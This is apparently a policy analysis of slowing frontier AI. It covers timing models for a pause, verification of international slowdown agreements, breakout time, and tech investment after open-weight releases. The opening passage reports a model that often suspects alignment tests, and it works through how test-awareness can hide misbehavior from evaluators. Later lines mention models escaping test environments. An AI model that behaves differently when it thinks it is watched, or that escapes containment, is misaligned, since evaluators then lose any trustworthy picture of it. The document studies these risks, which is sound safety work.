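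A low rate of misaligned behavior in testing is harder to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

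If a model suspected a test 96% of the time and always behaved well when it did, testers would see it misbehave only 2% of the time, even if it misbehaved in half of the remaining cases. This is a worst case, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without believing in it or acting differently. The British figure also comes from a different test from Anthropic's. Still, the example suggests that stronger models can make safety research harder as well as easier. More time would help only if researchers used it to find better tests or ways of checking a model that don't rely on its behavior.

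Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, could provide such checks. On December 3 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it would put less effort into fully explaining neural networks and more into safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to explain completely. The team had had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already used such tools in its monitoring, but the team didn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

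Both sides can find support in this. The team now plans about a year or two ahead, so a delay of that length could roughly double the time available for the work that is going well. The team has moved away from seeking a full understanding of how a model works, which is closer to what advocates of a halt want before anyone builds superintelligence. The difficulty of that goal fits their expectation that it will take decades. However, a change of priorities doesn't show how fast research advances. Researchers who expect dangerous models soon have reason to choose quick projects, and might choose differently if they knew they had ten years. A delay announced in advance may therefore be worth more than several short extensions of the same total length.

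None of this evidence measures how much a year of work lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Finke calls judging such progress an open problem. It is easier to calculate how large the reduction would have to be.

### A break-even calculation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the number of deaths worldwide at about 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to the deaths of 0.375% of the people now alive. Lowering the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point saves 1% of people on average. The delay would therefore save more lives than it loses if it lowered that probability by more than 0.375 percentage points.

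Whether that is a lot depends on how large the risk is to begin with.

| Chance of catastrophe without the delay | Share of that risk a year's delay must remove |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 37.5% |
| 5% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 3.75% |
| 25% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.75% |

Scher and colleagues quote Amodei as seeing a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". If all of that were a risk of extinction, a year's delay would need to remove at most about 4% of the risk to be worthwhile. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, a year's delay would have to remove more than a third of it, and a delay of more than two years and eight months wouldn't be justified even if it removed the risk entirely.

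The longer the delay, the more it must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. A ten-year delay would need to reduce it by about 3.75 percentage points, and Lifland's estimates imply that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by far more, 47 points. Lifland's modeling suggests that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, which would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points.

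The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay is also slightly smaller when the risk is high, because earlier AI saves people only if it doesn't kill everyone first. At a risk of 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.3 percentage points.

The sum leaves out a great deal:

- It ignores future generations. Counting people who could live only if humanity survives would make a delay that lowers the risk of extinction much more valuable.
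- It counts lives, not years of life. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas a catastrophe would also kill children. This favors delay, unless AI would let old people live for centuries.
- It ignores relief from poverty and illness, which favors speed, and disasters that leave survivors, such as a permanent dictatorship, which favor a delay that makes them less likely.
- Existing AI could prevent some deaths during the delay, which would make waiting cheaper.
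- The reduction in risk must be a net one. A delay that let a reckless rival take the lead, or ended in a sudden jump in capability, could raise the risk.

### Bostrom's model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the same tradeoff for people now alive, but counts the years they have left. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching immediately beats never launching when

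1,400(1 − *x*) > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. By his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

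(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

At that point, waiting slightly longer would lose as many expected years of life through ordinary deaths as it would save through lower risk. If the risk is already below this level, launching at once is best in the model. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is only eight months, and the risk at launch is almost 19%. The best wait is short both when the risk hardly falls, because waiting gains little, and when it falls very fast, because a short wait is enough.

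The short wait depends heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 years of remaining life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a current rate of only 0.75%, because most people now alive are far from old age. The constant rate therefore exaggerates how many people would die in the first years of a delay. The table applies his formula to an initial risk of 20% at both death rates.

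| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Risk at launch | Best wait at 0.75% | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 20% | None | 20% |
| 5% | None | 20% | 10.7 years | 11.5% |
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% | 11.4 years | 6.0% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 4.4 years | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% | 1.8 years | 0.3% |

The longest waits in the table are slightly too long, because people alive today would be older after a decade and more of them would die each year. But if the risk fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be almost ten years even if their death rate rose to 0.9%. So Bostrom's method doesn't necessarily favor haste, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

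Bostrom's other assumptions also affect the length of the wait. In his version, discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the wait disappears. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Many of its results can fairly be read as such an argument, but with an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, even Bostrom's death rate leads to a wait of more than nine years.

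### Counting future generations

Ordinary deaths matter much less to someone whose main concern is whether humanity survives at all. For that person, the cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs that background danger against the danger of launching superintelligence. If *h* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and a successful launch would end that danger, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

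*h*/(*h* + *r*).

If the risk again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 29 years with a background danger of 0.1% a year, and the risk at launch is 0.9%. Raising the background danger to 0.3% a year shortens the best wait to 19 years and raises the risk at launch to 2.8%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. These waits are close to the decades that advocates of a halt expect, but only because the risk keeps falling throughout.

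*Existential Risk and Growth*, an economics paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), argues that slower growth usually wouldn't make humanity safer. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is 4.9%. If technology advances twice as fast and the stage lasts 25 years, the risk is 2.5%. If progress stops during the stage, extinction eventually becomes certain. Growth also makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The paper's 2025 revision concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

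This argument is good against a permanent halt to all technology but weak against slowing AI. It works best for dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as those from nuclear weapons. Building superintelligence is more like a single dangerous experiment. If the experiment is equally risky whenever people carry it out, speed makes no difference, but if safety research makes it less risky, waiting helps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed on dangers of this kind is ambiguous.

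Their main result also assumes that all technologies speed up together, whereas a slowdown in AI would let vaccine research and AI safety research continue. They give an example in which protective measures improve at a fixed pace, only the dangerous technology speeds up, and an avoidable catastrophe becomes certain, which is close to what advocates of pacing fear. The argument about wealth also depends on governments turning a greater willingness to pay for safety into policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination could prevent this, and competing AI companies lack coordination now.

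### An early pause or a late one

In the models so far, a year of safety research is equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks it would be most useful just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people in every field, but before they put it into wide use. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their research. This is the most plausible version of the claim that safety depends on capability.

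In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then by 25% over the next year, and more slowly after that. This means the risk falls by 23% over the five years before AGI, and what is left falls by 30% in the first four months afterwards. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and about 16 months if it is 50%. Bostrom's advice is to move quickly until AGI is reached and slowly after that, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

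These rates are assumptions, and recent experience gives reasons to doubt them. Researchers would have to contain an AGI while they studied it, and weaker models have already escaped from test environments. They would also have to test a system that was probably even better than current models at recognizing tests. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only when a failure is no longer reversible. If they are right, researchers who wait to pause until they can learn the most would start studying the problem when doing so is most dangerous.

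Amodei's plan falls between the two. He thinks current models are already useful enough to study, so he wants to slow down before AGI instead of hurrying towards it. That seems safer than Bostrom's advice if researchers can learn most of what they need from current models, but it uses up some of the public's patience earlier. Bostrom warns that people who think a pause came too early may refuse a later one. He also worries that a temporary moratorium could become permanent, or that an exemption for national security could push development into the military.

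Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, so a pause of nine or 16 months would probably require competitors to stop too. If the United States and China are in a close race, he suggests that both suspend large training runs for a limited time, possibly with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centers are idle.

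## Whether a slowdown could be verified, and for how long

A joint slowdown lasts only while each party is confident that the others are keeping to it. Inspectors might be able to verify a pause of a few months just by confirming that the biggest data centers were idle, as Bostrom suggests. Over several years, a government would have time to build a hidden data center, and better algorithms would let it do more with fewer chips.

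To verify a rival's slowdown, a government would need to know where the rival's chips are and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. It would also need to know whether the rival's researchers, or AI systems working in their place, are still looking for ways to make AI more capable. As Arnold pointed out about MAIM, governments can count chips much more easily than they can observe research.

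Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways to verify an agreement that a wealthy and skilled government might try to break. Most of the methods they describe would need years of development, but they think countries could probably verify many such agreements even at short notice. This is possible because physical access can often replace technology. Inspectors who can walk into a data center and count chips don't need chips that report their own location, but governments may find the visits harder to accept.

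| Method | What it reveals | What it can miss | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registries and inspections | How many chips each declared site holds | Chips that nobody declared | Usable now, given access |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Chips without the feature, or with a stolen key | Needs more secure chips |
| Power monitoring | How busy a site is | Training that looks like other work | Weak evidence on its own |
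| Limits on network connections | Whether chips could join a large training run | Small experiments | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Records of computation | Which jobs used the chips, and for how long | False descriptions and undeclared chips | Companies could start now, but independent checks need work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and the people in them | Small, loyal teams | Usable now |
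| Automated review of code and AI use | Forbidden research at declared organizations | Research elsewhere | Similar tools exist, but need adapting |

### Finding the chips

A registry starts with an inventory in which owners report their chips and inspectors count them, while cameras monitor whether any leave. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose that sellers check their customers' identities, much as banks do. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, which are hard to find and can work together over a network.

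The first count of chips matters most, because a chip left out of the registry at the start may never be added. If a country has enough chips for a hundred frontier training runs at once, an inventory that misses 1% of them leaves enough uncounted chips for one run.

New chips could help verify a slowdown by reporting their location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

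### Checking what the chips do

A data center's owner could show that the site had too little spare capacity for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide a million chip-days of work over 100 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 950,000 chip-days, at most 50,000 could have gone to something hidden. That is too little for a run that needs a million chip-days, but 20 such sites together could have completed it. Small gaps in the records therefore matter more if developers can spread training across many sites.

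Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. For this, rival governments would need a data center that both trusted not to leak the code, and Scher and Thiergart say that would be hard to arrange.

Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute would rely on similar records. Each company would log every job with its owner, its chip-hours, and the code and data it used, and publish a summary about every two weeks for the auditor to check. Larsen and Dean accept that a determined company could get around the basic version, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%. That is 40% more compute, but research would be only about 18% faster if its speed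 rises with the square root of compute, as it does in some models.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could distinguish training from other work if the chips' owner tried to hide the training. They see more promise in restricting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering customers' questions requires sending little more than text. A slow outside connection would therefore let a group of chips serve customers but keep it from contributing efficiently to a larger training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the company's code.

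### Checking research

Some useful experiments need very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers had created about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Eight chips is half the size of the smallest cluster the draft treaty would monitor, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

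The paper catalogs 28 ways to check or support a ban on such research. Eight target secret projects and 12 target organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors. Five concern the use of declared chips, and three would prevent dangerous models, algorithms and data from being created or spreading.

Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting secret projects, and both are available now. A treaty could copy the American program that gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties collected, and could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors may visit any site at short notice and the host can't refuse. No country has ever requested such an inspection, so the right to request one may be less useful than it seems.

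Inspectors could work inside declared organizations, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI tool could also read a company's code and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect the company's secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the tool had received all the code and that nobody had fooled it.

The draft treaty's inspectors would look for unfamiliar techniques in large training runs. This is useful even if some research stays hidden, because a cheater who discovered a better algorithm on a small secret cluster would want a large cluster to exploit it.

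Models that improve faster than their declared compute and methods can explain may also be a sign of forbidden research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into one scale and used simulated data to see how soon it would reveal a doubling in the pace of progress. With moderate noise, detection took two or three months. But the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so it is better for deciding where to inspect than for proving a violation. It also can't detect a model that inspectors have no access to.

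### When AI does the research

Interviews and whistleblowers are less useful if the researchers are AI systems. An AI system is easy to copy, harder to find than a person, and might not report a secret project. Such a project would then need a capable model and chips but very few people. Scher considers undeclared data centers the hardest problem for verification, especially if AI can do most research before an agreement starts.

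Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report on Anthropic that the company has already crossed this threshold. METR could investigate only because Anthropic gave it deep access over several months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where the compute goes. Embedded evaluators could check those figures at a cooperative company, but not at one operating in secret.

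Software on declared chips could scan AI systems' inputs and outputs for forbidden research. Monitoring AI this closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but the software would also scan customers' private requests. Scher warns that governments could misuse these tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research and political opposition.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that secretly breaks an agreement needs to reach a forbidden capability. Suppose a frontier developer could train the forbidden model in 100 days, and a cheater has a hidden cluster a tenth the size. The cheater needs 1,000 days. If algorithms improve during the pause, it needs less. In general, if the normal run takes *D* days, the secret cluster is *n* times smaller, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, a run that starts after *T* years takes

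*nD*/*a*<sup>*T*</sup> days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Start at once | Start after one year | Start after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 days | 1,000 days | 1,000 days |
| Threefold | 1,000 days | 333 days | 111 days |
| Sixfold | 1,000 days | 167 days | 28 days |

An annual inspection would come in time to catch a 1,000-day training run but could miss a 111-day run. A limit that was easy to enforce at first could therefore become very hard to enforce two years later, even if the cheater acquired no more chips.

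The cheater might also finish sooner by delaying its start. If algorithms improve threefold a year and it can't change them during a run, its best plan is to wait about a year. It then finishes around 700 days after the pause began, compared with 1,000 if it had started at once. With sixfold improvement, it finishes after about 530 days. The other parties therefore have 17 to 23 months to find the cluster, rather than the 33 months calculated from its size alone.

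This is the strongest argument for restricting research as well as compute. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, to a tenth of its former rate, a threefold yearly improvement would shrink to about 12% a year. After two years at that rate, the secret run would still take about 800 days.

### Whether compute limits still capture the frontier

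The yearly improvement is uncertain. Ho and his coauthors estimate it in two steps. They assume that a model's capability is

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is its training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of its algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to *b*. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *e*<sup>Δ*b*/*k*</sup>. With a *k* of 0.168 and a yearly rise in *b* of about 0.3, the answer is roughly six.

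But the individual families give central estimates of four, five and 20, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The estimate also assumes that better algorithms help small and large runs equally, and it predates 2026, when progress seems to have accelerated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the prediction errors of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Part of that acceleration may come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms.

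Going by Kaplan's December statement, a rule that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that many of these models took far less than that.

The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would still have covered a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, because it is a hundred times lower. But if the compute needed to match that model fell threefold each year, someone could match it within the limit after about 4.2 years, or after about 2.6 years if it fell sixfold. Compute limits set well below the frontier can therefore still work, but only with the research restrictions or regular reductions described earlier. The European Union's AI Act offers a precedent for quick reductions, since it lets the European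 Commission revise compute thresholds without a full vote of Parliament.

The disclosure worried some supporters of Plan A. The plan would make labs publish their research, and it assumes that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use that research dangerously. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) suggested that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough, or might be already. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so its strongest ones might have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods could match it with a third of that, or 10²⁶ FLOP. Doing that much computation in 100 days would still take about 12,000 H100s running at full rated speed, and more in practice. A cluster that size is much easier to find than 16 chips, but a cheater willing to wait 1,000 days would need only a tenth as many H100s.

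A better reply is Kaplan's point that finding better algorithms also takes compute. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and others help only in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A cheater with a small cluster might dismiss such a method. The need for large experiments makes breakout slower than the table suggests if the cheater has to do its own research, but not if others publish their results or spies steal them.

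Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes limiting how well models can predict text, which would account for better algorithms as well as more chips. But this measure misses gains from later training, and developers could manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse and might stay under the limit. Inspectors would also need access to a model to test it, so the measure couldn't help them find a secret one.

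### An agreement with a clock

Breakout time also falls when chips accumulate, which is the source of the 18.9-month deadline in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his main example, a leader and a follower stop when AI can automate machine learning engineering. If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. The second source dries up as it catches up, which is why it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If its own research advances at speed *a*, the gap is *G*, and learning from the leader closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month, a follower whose research speed stays constant catches up in

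(1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader.

In the full model, compute doubles every six months even while both countries obey the pause. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's research could be twice as fast after a year. This shortens the response window, Gan's term for the time the leader has to discover cheating and restart its own program, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

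Suppose each country values keeping the agreement at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If a cheater has a chance *c* of being caught in time, which would lead back to a race, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*c*. Cheating is then worth less than keeping the agreement if *c* is at least 32%. As the time available to catch a cheater shrinks, maintaining that chance takes more monitoring, and what each country spends on it reduces the 1.5 it gains by not racing.

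| Months into the pause | Response window | Detections per month needed | Value of agreement after monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months, when its value drops below 1 and the window is 6.9 months long. If the leader needs two months to restart, the value drops below 1 after only 10.9 months.

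A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68% of the time. Catching 90% of attempts, even at the start of the pause, would require each country to spend about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Governments that regard even one undetected violation as a catastrophe would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

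Gan's equations imply that by the end of Plan A's five-year pause, the follower would need only about 1.1 months to catch up. For the agreement to survive that long, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what he assumes, and even then a leader that took a month to restart would have almost no chance to respond. The comparison is imperfect, because Plan A pauses at a higher level of capability and includes threats against data centers, which Gan leaves out. But it shows that a monitoring system good enough at the start of the pause might detect violations far too slowly by the end.

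Several changes would move the deadline:

- If both countries also had to do the same safety research, the agreement would be less dangerous and worth more to them. It would last 25.5 months.
- If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. No agreement would be possible at the assumed cost of monitoring, though one could start at half that cost.
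- If the countries were equal in capability too, and a 12-month lead was decisive, the agreement would last 12.4 months. If a six-month lead was enough, it could never start.
- Slower growth in compute would help. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the recent growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year, whereas Gan assumes fourfold. By his formula, the agreement between equals would then last about 16.6 months.

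### How far to trust the deadline

Gan says there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much each country values survival or control, two of the inputs that determine the model's date. Gan also assumes that every detection is correct, that a cheater can't stop once it starts, and that governments decide once instead of repeatedly renewing the agreement. False alarms would make cooperation harder, but the prospect of future renewals could make it easier.

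The most questionable assumption is that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's own calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example if the follower could use its AI for an attack.

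The threat to restart must also be believable. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. With the 80% from his simulations, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join such a race, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Six months of safety research lower the risk enough for the threat to work, but the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. This seriously weakens any pause enforced by the threat of ending it, because the threat is less credible the more dangerous AI is.

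Replacing agreements with domestic rules could be worse. In Gan's simulations, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If only the leading country makes its researchers use older models, a rule similar to Amodei's waiting period, the chance rises to 87% because the follower catches up just when AI is most dangerous. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance to 27%.

Capping the number of chips would remove the time limit in Gan's model, but better algorithms would still shorten breakout time. The draft treaty restricts both chips and research, so its breakout time should shrink most slowly, but it requires the most intrusive inspections. Plan A lets chips accumulate and makes most research public, so it depends much more on inspectors finding every large cluster. A slowdown of a year or two could rely mainly on existing methods, provided the first inventory of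 chips was nearly complete.

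## What happened to spending after strong open-weight releases

Investors could slow frontier AI development without a treaty or inspectors by declining to fund it. If Ball is right that open-weight models deter capital spending, investors will do this. The releases of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 are two tests of this claim. Both came close to the best closed models, and stock markets fell soon after each release.

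### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on January 20, 2025, under a license that lets anyone use, change and sell it. The company reported that R1 matched o1, OpenAI's model for step-by-step reasoning, in mathematics and coding, and Epoch AI (2025) agreed that the two were level on benchmarks. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, 96% less than the $60 OpenAI charged for o1, according to VentureBeat.

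Investors took a week to react. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $589 billion, the largest one-day loss of value in US stock market history. The Edge Singapore reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100 nearly 3%.

The fall is weaker evidence for Ball's argument than its size suggests. Investors seem to have worried mainly that the industry would need fewer chips because DeepSeek had trained a strong model cheaply. A closed model trained just as cheaply would have raised the same worry. Mowshowitz thinks investors also misread the cost by comparing the roughly $6 million computing bill for one DeepSeek training run with the entire budgets of American labs. He adds that anyone who wants to run R1 has to buy or rent chips.

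Stocks soon recovered, and the companies building data centers spent more than expected. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together spent over $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 76% more than a year earlier, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025). Alphabet raised its spending forecast for the year to as much as $93 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Alphabet lifts capex to USD93b as earnings beat forecasts*. The economist Joe Brusuelas told Axios that the companies' plans had exceeded expectations for 2025 "by an unusual order of magnitude" (*The AI investment surge is getting even bigger*, 2026).

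Microsoft began scaling back its data center plans in late 2024, before R1 came out, so the pullback did not begin as a response to R1. Microsoft was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time. It slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity, and told investors that its capex would grow more slowly. It reversed that guidance a quarter later, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

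### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave it 57 points on its index of ability. K3 ranked third, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but behind the two companies' best public models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The next-best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, scored 51. Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models and probably about six. K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

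On July 17 the Nasdaq fell 1.4% and the S&P 500 fell 1%, while Taiwan's main index lost more than 6%. The chipmaker TSMC dropped 7% although it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, as Gordon (2026) noted in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. SoftBank, whose shares investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI's, fell 9%. That fits Ball's argument, but Zhipu, which also develops open models, fell almost 30%, so investors apparently expected K3 to hurt open competitors as well as closed ones.

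K3 wasn't the only bad news that day. Towfighi and Isidore reported in *Nasdaq, S&P 500 drop 1% after China's latest AI breakthrough* that chip stocks had been falling since late June and that American attacks in Iran had pushed up the price of oil. Sameer Samana of Wells Fargo said that markets "were just looking for any excuse to sell".

Stocks slumped again on July 28, the day after Moonshot released the weights. South Korea's main index lost nearly 11%, and the Nasdaq 100 was down 9.7% from its record. Roytburg (2026), in *'A lot of panic around the AI investment'*, lists three explanations circulating at the time: the stock market debut of a Chinese memory maker, reports of progress in Chinese chipmaking equipment, and fear that American companies were overspending on AI. None is specifically about open models, though cheap competition could add to the fear of overspending.

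### What the largest companies spent

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the 2026 spending forecasts that the four companies gave at three points in the year. The October forecasts are the latest available. The table's figures are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Spent in 2024 | Spent in 2025 | 2026 forecast, early in the year | 2026 forecast, July | 2026 forecast, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
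| Amazon | 84 | 135 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 92 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 251 | 416 | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Platformonomics, the blog where Fitzgerald tracks this spending. They include leased equipment, and each company's 2024 figure is calculated from the growth rate he gives. The early forecasts for Alphabet and Meta match those in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* and Meta's 2025 results.

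Bloomberg, cited by Axios, put the 2025 total lower, at $359 billion. Epoch AI explains that companies define capital spending differently; Microsoft, for example, includes new leases, while Alphabet reports only cash purchases. Growth rates are therefore reliable only within a single series. Comparing Bloomberg's total for 2025 with Fitzgerald's for 2026, for instance, would suggest that spending had doubled.

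In Fitzgerald's series, spending grew faster each year. The four companies' spending rose 62% in 2024, from $155 billion in 2023, and 66% in 2025, the year of R1. The October forecasts imply a rise of 73–78% in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised their forecasts within about two weeks of K3's debut, though they had presumably settled most of those plans before they saw it.

Microsoft is the exception, since its forecast fell from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July. However, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) annotated the lower figure "but still $190b", which suggests that Microsoft's spending plan had changed less than its forecast. In October the company cut the forecast by another $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said on a call, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, *Why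 Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026).

In the third quarter of 2026, which began about two weeks before K3's debut, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending will likely reach a trillion dollars that year, barring "some serious 'pacing'" of AI.

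The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year before. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. If capital spending keeps growing at this rate, the companies will need more outside money, so investors' doubts could constrain them more in 2027 than in 2025.

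Some investors were already doubtful in October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its results and Amazon's about 7%, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. Chittum attributes Alphabet's fall largely to slower growth in its search business, which investors fear AI will replace.

### Prices

The per-token discount on the best open model shrank between the two releases. R1 cost 96% less than o1, while K3 cost 50% less than GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% less than Fable 5. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for its predecessor.

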